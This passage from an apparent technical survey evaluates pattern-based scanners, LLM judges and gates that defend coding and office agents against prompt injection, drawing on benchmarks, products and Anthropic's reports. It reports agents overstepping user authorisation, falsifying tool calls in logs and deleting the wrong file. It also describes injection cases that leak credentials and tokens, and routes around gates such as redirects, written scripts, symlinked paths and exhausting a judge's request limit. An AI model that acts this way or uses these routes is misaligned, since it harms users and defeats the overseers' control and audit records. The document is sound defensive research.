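The result on length may not apply to live monitoring, because the edited step is always the last one in the run and a guardrail never has to find it among later calls. Chen and colleagues offer another explanation for the result: tool descriptions take up most of a short run, while the agent's behaviour takes up more of a long one.

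They also found that a model's score correlated strongly with its ability to work with structured data, at about 0.8, and hardly at all with its resistance to jailbreaks, at 0.05. A pattern scanner avoids the difficulty of parsing structured data because it extracts the fields with ordinary code, but it still has to decide whether the values in those fields are acceptable.

The two injection categories are poorly suited to testing tool-call scanners. Chen and colleagues changed only the tool's description or result, and the agent's call stayed the same as in the harmless original. A scanner that read only the call's name and arguments would therefore have to classify both versions the same way. These runs test whether a guardrail detects malicious text, and they end before the agent could act on it.

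### Attacks that a tool-call scanner is likely to miss

Signatures have the most difficulty detecting attacks that use a tool the agent is allowed to use and a destination it is allowed to contact. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent can complete the user's task and still disclose private data, so a successful result is not evidence that the session was safe. As the example with the legal emails showed, a rule that reads only the call cannot distinguish a malicious disclosure from an identical call that another user would authorise.

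The nearest case in ACE is an attack on the agent's preferences, which can change what the agent chooses without an obviously forbidden action. Even when their training data included this attack family, the detectors averaged only 0.687 on the tools and transcript and 0.701 on system calls. Combining the two raised the average to 0.834, but the test had only 29 successful attacks of this kind.

Other attacks spread the harm over several steps. In TraceSafe's runs with internal data leaks, a tool's result reveals an internal value, and the agent later passes that value to a tool that doesn't need it. Llama Guard caught 1% of these leaks but all the leaks of personal data, probably because personal data is recognisable in a single call, while an internal value looks suspicious only in light of where it came from. A signature would have the same difficulty unless the value had a known format.

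*Unsafer in Many Turns* reports that agents became substantially less safe when researchers divided a harmful task over several turns. Scanners usually address this with session rules, but no one has properly tested AgentTrust's. ACE doesn't test them either, because Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the planted action in both attack designs that chained web pages and files.

Rules that look for particular wording miss paraphrases. One of Cisco's rules searches tool descriptions for phrases that pressure an agent into taking an extra action. King and colleagues worded the same pressure differently, so the rule did not match.

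Addresses are harder to vary than wording, but an attacker can often get the same result through another command or tool, and can keep trying until one goes undetected. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat many defences that had looked strong in earlier tests.

Finally, some effects never reach the tool-call log. A tampered server can do what the agent asked and also read a credential file, and the log will show only the normal call and its normal result. ACE includes 244 successful attacks in which a server copied data into a log of its own. The next table gives average scores for the ten detectors on these and two other kinds of attack, all with the attack family in the training data:

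| Attack | Tools and transcript | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft through a server's own logging | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Direct read of credentials | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| False reference planted in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

Detectors working from the tools and transcript did little better than guessing at theft through logging, although they had trained on such attacks. Better signatures for tool calls would not help, because the transcript doesn't show the credentials being read or copied. System calls did reveal the theft, but they were much less useful for detecting planted references, which change only the text that the agent reads and writes.

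So an operator needs both records to catch both kinds of attack. But King and colleagues could reliably link a system call only to a session, and they describe linking it to a particular tool call as a harder, unsolved problem. For now, an operator may be able to tell from system calls that a session went wrong, but not which tool call caused the harm.

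## Deployed products and reported incidents

Several pattern scanners are available for coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's machine. Most published figures for these scanners measure speed, and nearly all come from the scanners' makers. Anthropic has published more detailed error rates for a gate that uses a language model, and has described attacks on its own products step by step.

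### Sage and Prismor

Sage is an open-source scanner from the security company Gen Digital. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer between AI agents* (March 2026), it checks shell commands, web fetches and file writes through hooks in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. A hook lets other software inspect an action before the agent carries it out. The article doesn't mention file reads, so an operator who wants to catch reads of credential files would need to test whether calls to the agent's own file-reading tool pass through Sage.

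Sage applies local rules for dangerous patterns and uses a cloud service to check whether a web address is known for malware, phishing or scams. For software packages, it checks whether the package exists in the public registry, how old it is and whether the file has a bad reputation. These checks could help catch the misspelled package names that AgentTrust's rules missed, since a package made for an attack is likely to be new. The address check is a denylist, so it can miss new domains.

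Only hashes of addresses and packages leave the machine. Keeping commands and file contents local protects the user's privacy, but it also means the cloud service can't judge what a command does. Users can turn both services off and rely on the local rules alone.

Gen Digital promises in *sage-openclaw*, the page for its OpenClaw plugin, that an error in Sage will never block the agent. AgentTrust instead sends the call to a reviewer if its scanner crashes. Gen Digital's approach keeps a bug in Sage from stopping a developer's work, but a call that makes Sage fail would run unchecked.

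Gen Digital's product page for *Sage* shows the scanner blocking a download from a test site for malware filters. This confirms that the scanner is connected, but it is little evidence of how well it stops attacks from unlisted sites. Help Net Security's article gives no miss rate or false positive rate. In its announcement, Gen Digital asks users to report detections that are too noisy or not strict enough.

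Prismor, an open-source scanner from PrismorSec, checks tool calls from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other agents. According to Help Net Security's *Prismor* (September 2026), the scanner's rules start in observe mode, which logs each call and any finding but blocks nothing until the user chooses which rules to enforce.

The PyPI page *Immunity Agent*, which covers an earlier version of the software, suggests using observe mode for the first 24 to 48 hours in a new workspace. That is long enough to find a rule that fires on routine work every hour, but may be too short to find one that would interrupt a monthly task.

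The earlier version of Prismor had 56 rules in ten categories, including destructive commands, reads of credential files and commands that send secrets out. The page's summary doesn't mention internal addresses or browser cookies. According to its README, the current version can also restrict outgoing traffic to an allowlist and detect requests to bare IP addresses. The IP address check might catch some requests to internal machines.

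PrismorSec measured an added delay of 0.8 milliseconds per call over 10,000 simulated sessions, which is too short to slow an agent down noticeably.

PrismorSec also scores each of its three preset configurations for coverage and friction. The preset for feature work on unfamiliar code gets 31% coverage and 9% friction. The strictest preset, which cuts off the network and the shell, gets 100% coverage and 90% friction. Neither Help Net Security's article nor the README defines these scores. Coverage could mean the share of known risks that some rule addresses, or the share of test attacks that the preset blocks. Friction could mean the share of harmless calls that the preset interrupts, or only an estimate of inconvenience.

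An operator therefore can't convert these scores into a miss rate and a false positive rate. The strictest preset's scores still broadly make sense, because an agent without shell or network access can do little damage but also can't do much of a developer's work.

Prismor has an optional component for detecting injections reworded to avoid its patterns. A quick check handles the clear cases and a language model judges the rest. PrismorSec reports "+30% recall" on more than 800 cases, with no additional false positives. This could mean either an increase of 30 percentage points or a relative increase of 30%. If the rules alone caught half the attacks, the component would raise recall to 80% under the first reading and 65% under the second.

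Another component plants fake credential files and raises a critical alert if the agent reads one. No ordinary task needs those files, so this signature should cause few false alarms, except when an agent searches every file in a folder. It won't catch an attacker who wants only data already in the agent's context.

The Falco project, whose system-call rules flagged every session in the ACE corpus, now has a tool for coding agents called Prempti. *Introducing Prempti* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, describes it as an agent-level policy layer that complements a sandbox but does not replace it. The developers write that they are still working out the right default policies, and ask users which rules they have written and what those rules caught.

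### Anthropic's measurements

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of these requests with an LLM judge that decides whether an action may run. The kinds of mistakes the judge makes are also relevant to pattern scanners, though its error rates don't apply to them.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system automatically allows a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, as well as edits inside the project folder. A classifier checks all other calls, and it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic tested. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results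 because injected text usually arrives in them.

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags a call, it considers the same evidence again with written reasoning. Anthropic measured both stages:

| Test | Measure | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic's staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
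| 52 real overeager actions | Actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | Attempts let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a credential it happened to find. No attacker is involved, so 17% is not a miss rate for prompt injection. The sample is also small. About nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%.

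In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared code, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. A signature can also detect a forced overwrite, but it would block it even when the user had asked for it.

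Anthropic tested a version of the classifier that received only the tool calls. It missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A pattern scanner that reads only tool calls works with the same information.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports Claude Opus 4.7's own resistance to prompt injection on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone could explain the increase, since 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would produce at least one success about 9.5% of the time.

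These rates measure how often the model follows injected instructions, before any scanner checks its calls. A more resistant model is safer for the user, but because it makes fewer injected calls, a larger share of the scanner's alerts are false (the base-rate effect).

Anthropic published newer results in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default on several of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one of their permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and not on their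 own code, but Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts. A scanner that sends doubtful calls to the user may therefore stop few of them.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. The same upload can be routine or a leak depending on who can read the destination, and a pattern scanner could also use that information if it were available.

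Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 indirect injections, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the test provides little evidence about the gate itself, because the models resisted nearly every attempt without it. With permission checks off, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two successes if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. The ten repetitions of each injection are also closely related, so the result is better treated as zero successes in 72 separate scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

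Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time in the automatic review mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of that mode.

The programmer Simon Willison, who writes often about prompt injection, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study would still have run, and asks for more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before the tests, and the helper steals data. The call to the helper looks like normal preparation for the tests. The package checks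 in Sage or Prismor might catch the helper if it is new or already known to be malicious, provided they cover the command that fetches it.

### How common injection attempts are

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for prompt injections. According to SC Media, the April 2026 study found harmless pranks, attempts to manipulate search rankings and attempts to steal data. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

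That increase shows that people are planting injections in public pages, but not how often an agent reads or obeys one. In the earlier base-rate calculation, 32% more malicious calls would raise the share of alerts that are real only from about 0.8% to about 1%. The archive also excludes private channels such as support tickets and email, which an attacker with a particular victim in mind has more reason to use.

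Gen Digital's researchers report a much higher rate for OpenClaw skills, which are add-ons that extend what the agent can do. They found malicious instructions in nearly 15% of the skills they observed. Gen Digital sells security products, and its figure is a share of the skills on offer, which doesn't measure how many people installed the malicious ones.

SC Media's article describes the threat as still mostly theoretical, because the best-known cases are research demonstrations, and says that no widely understood disaster has yet occurred at a large company. Successful attacks may also go unnoticed, since some leave only ordinary calls in the log.

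### Three cases and the signatures that would fire

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent a phishing email asking an employee of the company to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine set-up work, but one step told the agent to read the file with the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. This was a direct injection, since the instructions came through the user.

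The second case concerns Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which ran in a virtual machine that could reach only a short list of permitted domains. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's API. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file service with that key, so they arrived in the attacker's account. An outside party reported the weakness, and Anthropic mentions no customer who lost data through it.

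In the third case, an attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for the agent that sorts tickets. Using only approved tools, the agent reads authentication tokens from the company's database and posts them in a public comment thread. Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* presents this as a demonstration by researchers at the security company Trend Micro. Park names no victim but says the scenario is not hypothetical, since users had downloaded a vulnerable database connector of the kind involved more than 100,000 times. Those downloads don't show that anyone carried out the attack.

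Neither Anthropic nor Park reports running a pattern scanner on these calls. The verdicts in the next table are inferences from the published descriptions:

| Case | Internal address | Browser cookie | Outside host | Other rules that might fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phished employee | No | No | Yes, if the host is not on the allowlist | Read of a credential file; credential read followed by an outside request |
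| Upload to a permitted domain | No | No | No, judging by destination | A pattern for API keys |
| Tokens in a public comment | No | No | No | A pattern for secrets, if the tokens have a known format |

Signatures would do best on the phishing case. Anthropic found that its model's defences couldn't help there because they depend on the user's intent, and the user had pasted in the request. A signature doesn't depend on who made the request, which is usually a weakness, but here it means that sending credentials to an unknown host would be flagged even when the user asked for it. The encoding would defeat a pattern that matches the credentials, but not a rule that matches the file's name or the destination.

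The scanner would have to block the call, because sending it to the user for review would leave the decision to the employee whom the email had already fooled. Anthropic recommends controls on outgoing traffic and on access to the credential file. These controls apply whatever the user intended. Auto mode's classifier is now also designed never to approve a certain category of actions, which includes data theft.

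The upload to Anthropic's own service shows a limit of allowlists. Cowork needs that domain to work, but allowing it also allowed everything a caller can do there, including uploading files to somebody else's account. A pattern for API keys might match the attacker's key, but it would also match a developer's legitimate work with the same service. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request only if it carries that machine's session token. This is also a fixed rule, but it is precise because the proxy can identify the session's token. Anthropic placed the proxy inside the machine because its servers could not distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

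The public comment closely resembles the last call in the earlier ticket 4127 example. Park's statement that the incoming ticket contains nothing for a signature to catch concerns filters on incoming text. A signature has a slightly better chance of catching the outgoing comment, but only if the tokens have a recognisable format, because a broad pattern for long random strings would also flag order numbers and file identifiers.

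Restricting the agent's access would be more reliable than pattern-based detection. An agent that sorts support tickets probably doesn't need the table of authentication tokens, and role-based permissions could keep it out. Park dismisses such permissions because they control which tables an agent can open, not which rows. That objection is stronger when the stolen rows belong to other customers and are in a table the agent needs.

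Park also describes a ticket that makes the agent encrypt every customer's email address with a key that only the attacker has. None of the three signature families covers this attack, because it sends no data out and involves no unusual host. A rule against bulk changes to the customer table would stop it, but only if someone had written that rule beforehand.

### Keeping the log accurate

Anthropic warns that after an injected tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call and no later sign of the attack. This fits the upload and the public comment, but it is too pessimistic for the phishing case, where a scan afterwards could find a read of a credential file followed by a request to an unfamiliar host.

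Scanning logged tool calls for malicious patterns also depends on an accurate log. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, found small-scale falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. Operators should therefore prevent agents from accessing the software that writes the log.

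Prismor partly protects its log against tampering. It signs each entry and links it to the one before, so a later change or deletion breaks the chain. But a signature doesn't prove that an entry was true when it was written. Prismor also signs entries on the machine where the agent runs, so an agent that obtained the signing key might be able to produce a false history with valid signatures. Sending each entry to another machine as it appears would leave a copy that the agent can't rewrite. Prismor's optional link to a company dashboard can stream a version redacted to protect private data, but the redaction may remove the arguments that a scanner has to check.

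Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork asked why their security software couldn't inspect the agent. It couldn't because the virtual machine that contained Claude also shut the software out. Anthropic lets administrators export the event logs, which they can scan afterwards, but the company acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

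## Pattern rules as a check before execution

A pattern scanner can serve as a gate only if the agent can't avoid it or switch it off. James Anderson set out the classic requirements in 1972, in a planning study on computer security for the US Air Force. They apply to a reference monitor, the part of a system that checks each attempt to use a file, a program or another resource:

- Every attempt goes through the monitor.
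- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test it thoroughly.

A pre-execution gate does the same job for tool calls, so the same requirements apply to it.

### Routes around the gate

Many gates run as hooks, so they depend on the agent's software to call them before each action. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for the open-source agent OpenClaw that uses ten hooks. These cover the user's messages, tool calls, results, outgoing messages and the creation of sub-agents, among other things. They don't cover network connections that the agent's programs open themselves, and Li notes that PRISM is not a complete sandbox or a firewall for every program on the machine.

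*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) closes more of these routes by splitting the agent into two processes. The first talks to the language model. It can't read files or run commands, and it can connect only to the model and the second process. The second process checks each proposed call and carries it out. To test this isolation at each launch, the first process tries several actions that should be blocked, such as writing a file or contacting an unauthorised address. If any of them succeeds, Parallax does not start.

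A call can still set off actions that the gate doesn't inspect. Fokou's example is a script that the agent writes in one call and runs in another. Parallax checks the file write and the command that starts the script, but doesn't analyse the script's contents. Fokou suggests that a later version could automatically give extra scrutiny to any file the agent wrote. Until then, the operator has to limit the damage by restricting what a script can reach.

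Some attacks can succeed without a tool call, so no check on tool calls can stop them. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, one injection is meant only to make the agent recommend a particular place in its answer. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports four such successes among 140 attacked travel runs with its gate switched on.

### Tampering and size

PRISM's main component runs inside the OpenClaw gateway, the program it protects. It is easy to install because it requires no changes to the gateway's code, but an attacker who got code running in the gateway could interfere with the checks. Parallax keeps its checks in a second process, where compiled code blocks the agent from accessing the configuration and the audit log. Fokou acknowledges that an attacker who compromised that process's program file would defeat the whole design.

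Rule files need the same protection, since an agent that can edit the rules can permit itself anything. PRISM blocks calls that touch protected paths and watches selected files for changes. However, its path check compares text and doesn't follow symbolic links (file system entries that point to another file), so a harmless-looking path could lead to a protected file.

Patterns do best on Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse and test. PRISM has about 4,600 lines of code, including 1,900 for the dashboard. The plugin, proxy and shared library, which do most of the enforcement, total about 2,060. A security team can read that much code, although the checks also rely on the gateway and on Node.js, the software that runs them. Parallax is harder to analyse because it combines 37 pattern rules with a neural classifier and an LLM judge, and nobody can work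 through every verdict those models might give.

NOMOS uses rules simple enough for a program to check. A language model turns each sentence of an organisation's written policy, such as an airline's rules on changing a booking, into candidate rules, and the software keeps those that win a majority vote over five attempts. Each rule names the tools it applies to and one condition from a fixed list. The software then checks, without a language model, whether the rule can work at all.

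Many candidate rules could not work properly. One required customers to log in before any tool could run, including the two tools that log them in. Another required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status. When Yu and colleagues switched off the checks on candidate rules, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked properly. The checks examine each rule separately, so two rules can still block each other. They also cannot determine whether a rule means the same as the sentence it came from.

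### Facts that arrive after the gate's decision

Some facts that a rule may need appear only while a call runs or afterwards:

| Fact | When it is available | Where a rule can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name, arguments and earlier calls | Before the call | The gate |
| Address that a hostname leads to | When the connection opens | The tool's network code or a proxy |
| Destination of a redirect | After the first server replies | The same, once for each redirect |
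| Data that a command reads and uploads | While the command runs | A sandbox or an outgoing proxy |
| Content that the tool returns | After the call | A scan before the model reads it |

Suppose an agent asks to fetch a page from a public website. The gate looks up the site's address, finds that it is public and allows the call. The tool then looks up the name again and, as Syed warned, may get a different address. The site may also redirect the tool to an internal machine. Many tools follow redirects automatically within the same call, so the gate does not inspect the second request. The internal address never appeared in the arguments, so a longer list of its spellings would not help.

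The software that opens the connection should therefore also enforce a rule against internal addresses. This can be the tool's own network code or a proxy that all outgoing traffic has to use. The software should look up the hostname, check the address, connect to the address it checked, and repeat these steps for every redirect. A proxy also covers scripts that make their own connections, provided that the sandbox blocks any connection that bypasses it.

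The proxy can't replace the gate, because it usually has no record of the user's request or the agent's earlier calls. If the traffic is encrypted, it may be able to read only the destination. If an agent reads a credential file and then tries to upload something to an allowed host, a gate can block the upload because of the earlier read, but a proxy that checks only destinations would let it through.

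Scanning a tool's result can't stop the call that produced it, but it can affect the next decision. PRISM scans the results of selected tools, removes suspicious text before it is stored, and adds to the session's risk score. As the score rises, PRISM first adds a warning to the model's prompt, then blocks high-risk tools, and finally prevents the agent from starting sub-agents. Old signals expire, so one false alarm doesn't restrict the agent permanently, but an attacker may be able to wait for them to expire.

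### Block, hold or ask a judge

When a rule fires, the simplest response is to block the call and return an error. NOMOS names the rule and quotes the policy in the error, so the agent can correct its plan. Yu and colleagues tested this gate on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Without the gate, 66.3% of the airline agent's calls that changed data broke the policy, compared with 2.6% of the calls that ran when the gate was in place.

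The agent's success rate on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be due to chance, but its rate of succeeding two, three or four times in a row rose significantly. About 61% of the blocks were for missing confirmations, which the agent could fix by asking the customer.

A refusal can also make things worse. In one AgentDojo run under attack, the user wanted the agent to delete file 11. The gate refused that call, and the agent deleted file 1 instead. The gate allowed the second deletion because the number 1 appeared in the user's request, but only as a list item number.

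Holding a call for human review works only if the reviewer is careful. *Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenWall, a system built for OpenClaw-style agents. TokenWall referred 33.0% of attacks to a human, refused 54.5% and let 12.5% succeed. These shares add up to 100%, so the test counted every referral as a success for the defence. If reviewers approved dangerous requests at the same rate as the testers in Anthropic's study, about 41% of the attacks would succeed. A system also needs a default for requests that nobody answers. Parallax refuses the call after five minutes, and it limits the number of requests so that an attacker can't wear the user down.

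A gate can instead pass the call to an LLM judge, whose usefulness depends on the information it receives. TokenWall's judge receives the source and destination of the data and a summary of the owner's request, taken only from trusted records. Parallax's judge receives only the type of action and its contents. Fokou left out the rest to give an attacker less text to mislead the judge with, but this means the judge doesn't see the user's request either.

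### When no rule matches

AgentTrust allows any call that matches none of its rules. Parallax first checks each call against the operator's three lists, and denies it, sends it for further checks or allows it depending on which list it is on. If the call is on none of the lists, Parallax passes it to the pattern matcher and the neural classifier, and lets it run if neither flags it. The operator therefore doesn't have to list every possible call, but a new kind of attack can still get through if both the matcher and the classifier miss it.

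NOMOS has two types of rule, with opposite defaults for missing information. A precondition blocks a call until something is true, for example until the user has confirmed a payment. If the gate has no record of a confirmation, the call stays blocked. A prohibition blocks a call only while something is true, for example while the recipient is unknown. If the gate can't find a recipient, the call goes through.

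This caused a serious failure in AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The compiler had attached a rule about unknown recipients to tools with no argument called "recipient", so the rule never fired and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. Yu and colleagues then added a check that compares each rule with the tool's arguments and, where possible, substitutes a broader rule. After that, no attack succeeded, but the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

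The gate also needs facts from reliable sources. NOMOS records facts only from the user's messages and tool results, never from the agent's claims, so its records don't change if an injection causes the agent to write that the user has approved a transfer. But an attacker who could alter the fields of a tool result, such as a payment history, might still get false facts into the records. Yu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that made false claims in text, but not one that altered these fields.

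### When the checker fails

TokenWall blocks the transfer if its judge takes too long or returns a malformed report. Sage instead lets the agent continue. If PRISM fails to scan a tool result, it raises the session's risk score but doesn't stop the agent.

Parallax blocks a call if a check crashes or times out, with two exceptions. If the neural classifier isn't installed, Parallax shows a warning and uses pattern rules alone. It also limits the LLM judge to 100 requests a day by default, and relies on the earlier checks once the limit is reached. An attacker could try to use up the limit before sending the malicious call. Fokou maintains that the earlier checks are sufficient alone. But the judge stopped 73 of the 280 blocked attacks in the published breakdown, and Fokou reports no run without the judge.

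An operator can decide separately for each tool whether to let calls through when the check has a fault. A rule set could keep low-risk reads running, such as reads of a public file, and refuse every call that sends data out or can't be undone, such as a payment, where a mistake could be costly.

### Replaying rules before they block anything

A rule can work exactly as written and still block a legitimate tool call. To find such rules, Yu and colleagues test each rule against recorded runs in which the agent completed its task without a gate. For each pair of rule and tool, the software counts the recorded calls that the rule would have refused.

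One telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The language model turned this into a ban on sending a request while a bill was overdue, which is the only time a request makes sense. The rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it refused 47 of 49 payment requests, and the software flagged it. The same condition also applied to a tool for resuming a customer's phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The operator could therefore remove the condition from the payment request tool alone.

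The replay flags only combinations that refuse at least 90% of calls, so it finds badly broken rules but can miss milder errors. For example, it did not flag an airline rule that refused some cabin upgrades the policy allows. Another rule refused five of the six bookings in successful runs, just below the threshold. That high rate is less worrying because a live agent could ask for the missing confirmation and try again, whereas a recording continues as if the call had run. Some refusals may also be correct, since a successful run can contain a forbidden call that didn't affect the score.

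Replaying a log of harmless sessions against a rule provides an estimate of how much ordinary work the rule would interrupt, but not of how many attacks it would miss.

### A short list of forbidden acts

Some security engineers would use patterns alone to block a few acts that are almost never legitimate, such as requesting credentials from the cloud metadata service or sending a private key to an unknown host. A fixed rule can refuse such an act in microseconds, and the list of rules can stay short enough for people to review every entry.

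Fokou's results give this view some support. Neither Parallax's policy lists nor its pattern matcher flagged any of 50 routine actions, such as installing packages or building software. With so few actions tested, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. Both mechanisms also had to be extended first, because Fokou's early tests showed that the rules had missed common credential files and the system's password file, so even obvious entries are easy to forget.

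Li's preliminary tests suggest that fixed rules are better suited to enforcing policy than to detecting suspicious text. PRISM's policy checks, which cover matters such as who may use a tool and which commands are too dangerous, were correct in all 33 cases. Its scoring rules for suspicious text were correct in only 15 of 30. The published rates imply that these rules caught 10 of 16 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 14 harmless texts. Li wrote all the cases by hand and made half of the texts difficult on purpose, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

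Fixed rules can also perform comparably to a language model when the policy is clear. Yu and colleagues built an LLM verifier that read the whole conversation before each call that changed data. The airline agent's task success did not differ significantly between the verifier and the NOMOS gate. The verifier made the average run 74% longer, while the gate needed about three microseconds per decision. But NOMOS's rules test facts, such as whether a customer has confirmed a change, so this result is stronger evidence for deterministic rules in general than for text matching.

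A list of forbidden actions can miss attacks that aren't on it. Wang and colleagues tested several existing defences on CIK-Bench, a benchmark of 88 attacks on an agent's memory, identity and tools. OpenGuardrails, which they treat as a rule-based system, was the fastest and allowed all the harmless cases, but 45.5% of the attacks succeeded. Many of these attacks change what an agent remembers or whom it acts for, which a list of forbidden actions is unlikely to cover. An agent that uses such a list therefore needs another defence for the attacks the list misses.

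### Patterns beside a judge

Others see patterns as one layer of a larger system. They argue that rules and language models make different mistakes, so a gate can use rules, which need little computation, for clear cases and a model for doubtful ones. AgentTrust's combined version missed fewer dangerous calls than either part alone, which fits this view.

TokenWall has 13 pattern rules, but only two can block a transfer by themselves. One covers attempts to connect a private address to a tool or an outside channel, and the other covers unauthorised destructive acts. The other 11 look for things such as secrets, encoded text and unknown recipients. When one of them matches, TokenWall passes the matching text as a hint to a small language model on the user's machine. That model can allow the transfer, block it, remove the dangerous part or refer it to a person. A larger model reviews cases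 that remain uncertain.

This arrangement suits rules that are too noisy to enforce but can still be useful as hints. For example, an email address in a message is no reason to block the message, but the model can use the address to see where the data would go.

TokenWall let 37 of 38 harmless cases run, without asking a person about any of them, and added 0.69 seconds to each. Its attack success rate was 12.5%, slightly below the 14.7% of ClawKeeper, the best of the other defences. The difference is only two attacks, and another language model judged which attacks succeeded. TokenWall has a clearer advantage in speed and fewer interruptions. It took 16.9 seconds per attack case, compared with 64.3 for ClawKeeper, and referred about half as many attacks to people.

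These figures don't show how much the patterns contributed, because Wang and colleagues removed the small model, the larger model and the rewriting step in turn, but never the 13 rules. In a separate comparison, patterns cut the dangerous part out of a text in 40.7% of cases, compared with 66.7% for the small model.

Parallax also depends on several methods. Fokou sent 280 harmful calls directly to the gate, because the language models in early trials had refused to propose any. The next table compares the default setting with a stricter one:

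| Setting | Attacks blocked | Routine actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Strict | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The difference comes mainly from the neural classifier. By default, seven types of action, including file writes, emails and web requests, skip it and go to the LLM judge. In the strict setting the classifier checks them too, and it caused 14 of the 18 false alarms, while the judge caused the other four. The classifier was trained on prompt injections and ordinary text, not tool calls, so it often mistook the contents of a normal file or email for an attack.

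For most users, stopping the three extra attacks would not be worth blocking more than a third of their work. Both detection rates are probably higher than they would be for unfamiliar attacks, because Fokou measured them after adding the missing deny rules and 17 patterns. Fokou doesn't give the original score. The published breakdown also combines the patterns with the classifier, so it is unclear how many attacks the patterns caught. Together they stopped 163, the policy lists stopped 43, and one went to a simulated human reviewer.

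The three attacks that passed the default setting were a deletion in a temporary folder, a web request to a plausible address, and a command that lists the current session's settings. Each could also be a routine action. Better patterns might catch these three examples, but in general, telling such attacks from routine actions would require knowing what the user had asked for.

### Restricting the agent

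A third group of researchers would focus mostly on limiting what an injected agent can do. They favour allowlists, isolation and provenance tracking because these don't depend on recognising an attack. Provenance tracking, for example, uses the source of an instruction, which an attacker can't change by rewording it.

NOMOS shows how much one provenance rule can achieve. Its banking policy allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before. Seven of AgentDojo's nine banking attacks try to get money or data to a new recipient, so this rule covers them all, however the attacker words the injection. The next table gives results for all four groups of AgentDojo tasks, with Google's Gemma 4 26B as the agent:

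| Tasks | Attacks that succeed, no gate | Attacks that succeed, with gate | Harmless tasks completed, no gate | Harmless tasks completed, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

How many legitimate tasks the gate blocks depends on how often the agent has to act on something it has read. A user who asks the agent to pay a bill may expect it to find the account number in the bill. The gate blocks that payment because the user never gave the account number. Slack tasks often work this way, so the gate made the agent nearly useless for them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's example of the travel refund raises the same problem.

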